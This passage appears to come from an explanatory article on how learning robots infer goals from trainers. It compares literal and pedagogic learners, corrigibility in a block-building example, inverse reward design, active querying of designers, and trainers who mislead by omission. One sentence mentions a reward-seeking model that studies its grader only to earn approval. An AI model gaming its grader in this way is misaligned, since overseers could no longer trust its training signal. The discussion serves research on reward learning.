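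Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on data from 60 people in the experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which some participants walked back and forth over safe tiles to teach an observer. The robots had to guess which of eight reward functions a participant had. The pedagogic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching, as the theory predicts. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, although that difference wasn't significant. With simulated teachers, it had clearly outperformed the literal robot. Its model of teachers was a leading one from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these same demonstrations.

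Part of the reason is that people who are asked to teach don't always do it. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the participants in the teaching group, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the others. When Milli and Dragan simulated a teaching group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified.

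### A better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried a more accurate model of people, which mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. It was much better at predicting what the teachers did, but the robot's guesses about their goals did not improve.

They explain how this can happen with an example, adapted here to mazes. In a record of nine lessons, three were about cheese, and the trainer used a round maze in two of them and a square maze in one. The other six were about the corner, with two square mazes and four triangular ones. One model gets all these frequencies right. A second model differs only in wrongly expecting corner lessons to use square mazes two thirds of the time. The recorded mazes are four times as probable under the first model as under the second.

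To infer the goal, only the square maze matters, since both models treat a round one as proof of "cheese" and a triangular one as proof of "corner". If the learner considers the goals equally likely beforehand, the accurate model leaves it at 50% after a square maze. The inaccurate one gives "corner" two thirds, which matches the record, where two of the three square mazes were for corner lessons. Over those three lessons, the accurate model gives the true goals a joint probability of 1/8, and the inaccurate one gives them 4/27, which is higher. (Milli and Dragan print 8/81 for the second figure, which would reverse the result, but 4/27 follows from their own table.)

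The inaccurate model does better here because its error happens to offset an error in the learner's prior, which didn't reflect that corner lessons were twice as common as cheese lessons. With the right prior, the accurate model would do better. A learner that studies how trainers choose tasks should therefore also find out how common each goal is, or its more accurate model may not help.

The data come only from participants who demonstrated routes on small grids and didn't choose training tasks, and the proof applies only when the human and the robot want the same outcome. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that are easier to teach. That fits the paperclip game, where the human did the teaching and a literal robot was good enough.

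### Objections to the literal robot

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. Two blocks are in place, and each of them will add one more, the person first. In the first shape both new blocks go at the side. In the second, one goes at the side and one on top. A person who wants the first shape has to put her block at the side. One who wants the second can begin with either position, so a literal robot expects her to use the side half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the first shape is b, then after seeing a block at the side its belief is

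2b/(1 + b)

If b is 20%, the belief rises only to 33%, and the robot puts its own block on top. If the person puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, so it builds the second shape whatever she does. This happens whenever b is below a third, even if the robot assumes she is perfectly rational.

A pedagogic robot reasons that a person who wanted the second shape would have started by placing a block on top, because nobody who wanted the first shape would do that. It therefore interprets a block placed at the side as a request for the first shape, so the person can get either shape whatever the robot believed at the start. Lazarski and Fisac prove that such a robot is optimal when the human is perfectly rational and every goal has a distinct action that she can take without any loss. They tested it by calculation on the block example, without human participants.

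Their result is compatible with Milli and Dragan's ranking. Suppose 20% of people want the first shape and nobody is teaching. The literal robot builds the right shape 80% of the time and the pedagogic one only 60%, because half of those who want the second shape happen to start at the side. But a person who gets the wrong shape from the pedagogic robot can start on top next time, whereas nothing she learns will make the literal one build the first shape. Which robot is better therefore depends on whether she will be there to try again, and a trainer who has set a curriculum and left can't use the code.

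A literal learner also relies on a model of people. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* found that people who thought a teacher's examples were random drew overly broad conclusions. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares a robot that knows how a person is irrational with one that makes the standard assumption that the person's mistakes are random. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality itself. For instance, a short-sighted person may settle for a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. A robot that assumes her mistakes are random then concludes that the two rewards are worth about the same.

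How accurate a learner's model of its trainer must be depends on the kind of error in the model. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most linearly with the error in the model. So a better model of the trainer should usually improve the inferred reward, but a nearly correct model can still lead to a large error.

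### A middle course

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot interpret one of its designer's choices, the reward function, and leave another, the training environment, alone. The robot assumes that Alice, the engineer, wrote a function that works well in that environment. If M is the training environment and w is a candidate for the true reward weights, the likelihood is

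P(written reward | w, M) ∝ exp(β × w · φ)

Here φ lists the average feature totals the robot would collect in M if it followed the written reward, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. A candidate gains probability if the behaviour that the written reward produces in training would score well under that candidate. The robot can approximate these probabilities by acting as if it had watched β demonstrations by an expert in M.

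Alice's training environment has grass and dirt but no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero, and any weight a candidate gives to lava is multiplied by zero. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, those probabilities stay equal. This is true even if Alice's function includes an explicit lava weight, because that weight had no effect on anything she could have checked.

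Even a robot that is uncertain about the reward would walk straight across the lava if it maximised its expected score, because the three weights average zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it plan for the worst of the reward functions it still considers plausible. In their simulations, a robot that took the written reward literally often entered the lava, while the cautious one mostly went round. The cautious robot did less well when it relied on a classifier that had no category for lava and had to label it as grass, dirt or a target.

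Another of their tests resembles the problem of the cheese and the corner. The robot has two sensors whose readings match on all terrain in training. Later it meets cells that register as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The robot can't tell from training which sensor matters, so it heads for a target that registers on both. A mouse that planned this way and didn't know whether cheese or corners counted would go to both if it had time.

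The drawback is excessive caution. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the robot avoids a giant pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. It also ignores anything it could have learned from the lava's absence. Ignoring that evidence makes sense only if the robot can't tell a trainer who forgot lava from one who feared it.

### Asking, and being told

A learner can ask a question to settle what it could never work out from the curriculum alone. The mouse could request one maze with the cheese away from the corner and see what earns a reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a system that asks designers similar questions. Building on inverse reward design, it keeps a range of candidate reward functions and proposes the environment where the designer's next answer should narrow that range most. The designer then writes a reward function that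 works there too.

Fourteen robotics experts designed reward functions for a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane. In some rounds they used environments that the system proposed, and in others they used random ones or those that looked hardest. The system's proposals led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, in environments the experts hadn't seen. Crowded roads were often poor tests because earlier revisions of the reward function already handled them. One useful proposal was a road with only two other cars, where the current reward function made the car crash.

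The system can propose only environments its simulator can produce, so it won't query the designer about lava if nobody put lava in the simulator. The designer may also be unable to express the answer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward may not be among the functions the designer can choose from.

Reading too much into a curriculum does more harm when the learner can ask questions, because a confident learner doesn't ask them. Suppose asking a question loses 5 points and boxing the wrong toys loses 100. At 91% confidence in "red toys", the robot expects to lose 9 points by guessing, so it asks. If it assumes a more selective teacher and reaches 97%, it expects to lose only 3, so it goes ahead without asking. If the trainer had in fact run out of blue toys, only the robot that asked would find out.

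Often the trainer should just state the goal. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) distinguishes instructions, which specify what to do, from descriptions, which give information about the reward function. The instruction "Pick up that red toy" applies only until the toy is in the box, whereas the description "everything on the floor belongs in the box" also covers toys that nobody has pointed at.

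But verbal instructions can also leave parts of a goal unspecified. *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts a naive teacher, who picks any instruction that is true of the goal, with a pedagogical one, who uses only instructions that fit no other goal. An owner who wants her slippers might truthfully ask for "something warm for my feet" and get socks. Alice's reward function also stated her goal, in a language more exact than English, but it gave no guidance about lava.

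A trainer can also say how she chose the tasks, which may be easier than describing her goal completely. If she says "These were the only toys I could reach," the learner no longer has a reason to infer anything from the missing blue toy. In the experiment with the squeaking toy, an adult broke off her lesson, which gave children a similar explanation for what she left out, and they went on to find more of the toy's other functions. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* describes a related effect, in which children copy pointless steps more faithfully when a teacher presents them as the way "we" do it than when she presents them as one person's habit.

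### A trainer who misleads on purpose

Everything so far has assumed that the trainer and learner want the same result. The ranking of literal and pedagogic robots and the cooperative game both depend on this assumption. It can fail on the trainer's side or on the learner's, as with a reward-seeking model that studies its grader only to earn approval.

A trainer can mislead a pedagogical learner without lying. Suppose all the toys belong in the box, but the trainer wants the robot to leave the blue ones for her. She points to three red toys, correctly confirms that each belongs in the box, and stops. A robot that takes the examples literally remains 50% sure that only red toys belong, while one that expects her to choose helpful examples becomes 91% sure. False feedback would deceive both robots, but omission misleads only the one that draws conclusions from what the trainer leaves out.

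The robot can protect itself by allowing for such trainers. If it thinks that one trainer in ten would hide the blue toys in this way, the probability of three red toys under "all toys" is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, and its confidence in "red toys" falls from 91% to 84%. If it thinks half of all trainers would do it, its confidence falls to 65%. If it thinks all of them would, its confidence falls to 50%, which is where the literal learner started. This suspicion also makes an honest trainer's careful choices less useful, so a robot that knows who set its tasks can learn more from those tasks than one that has to guess.
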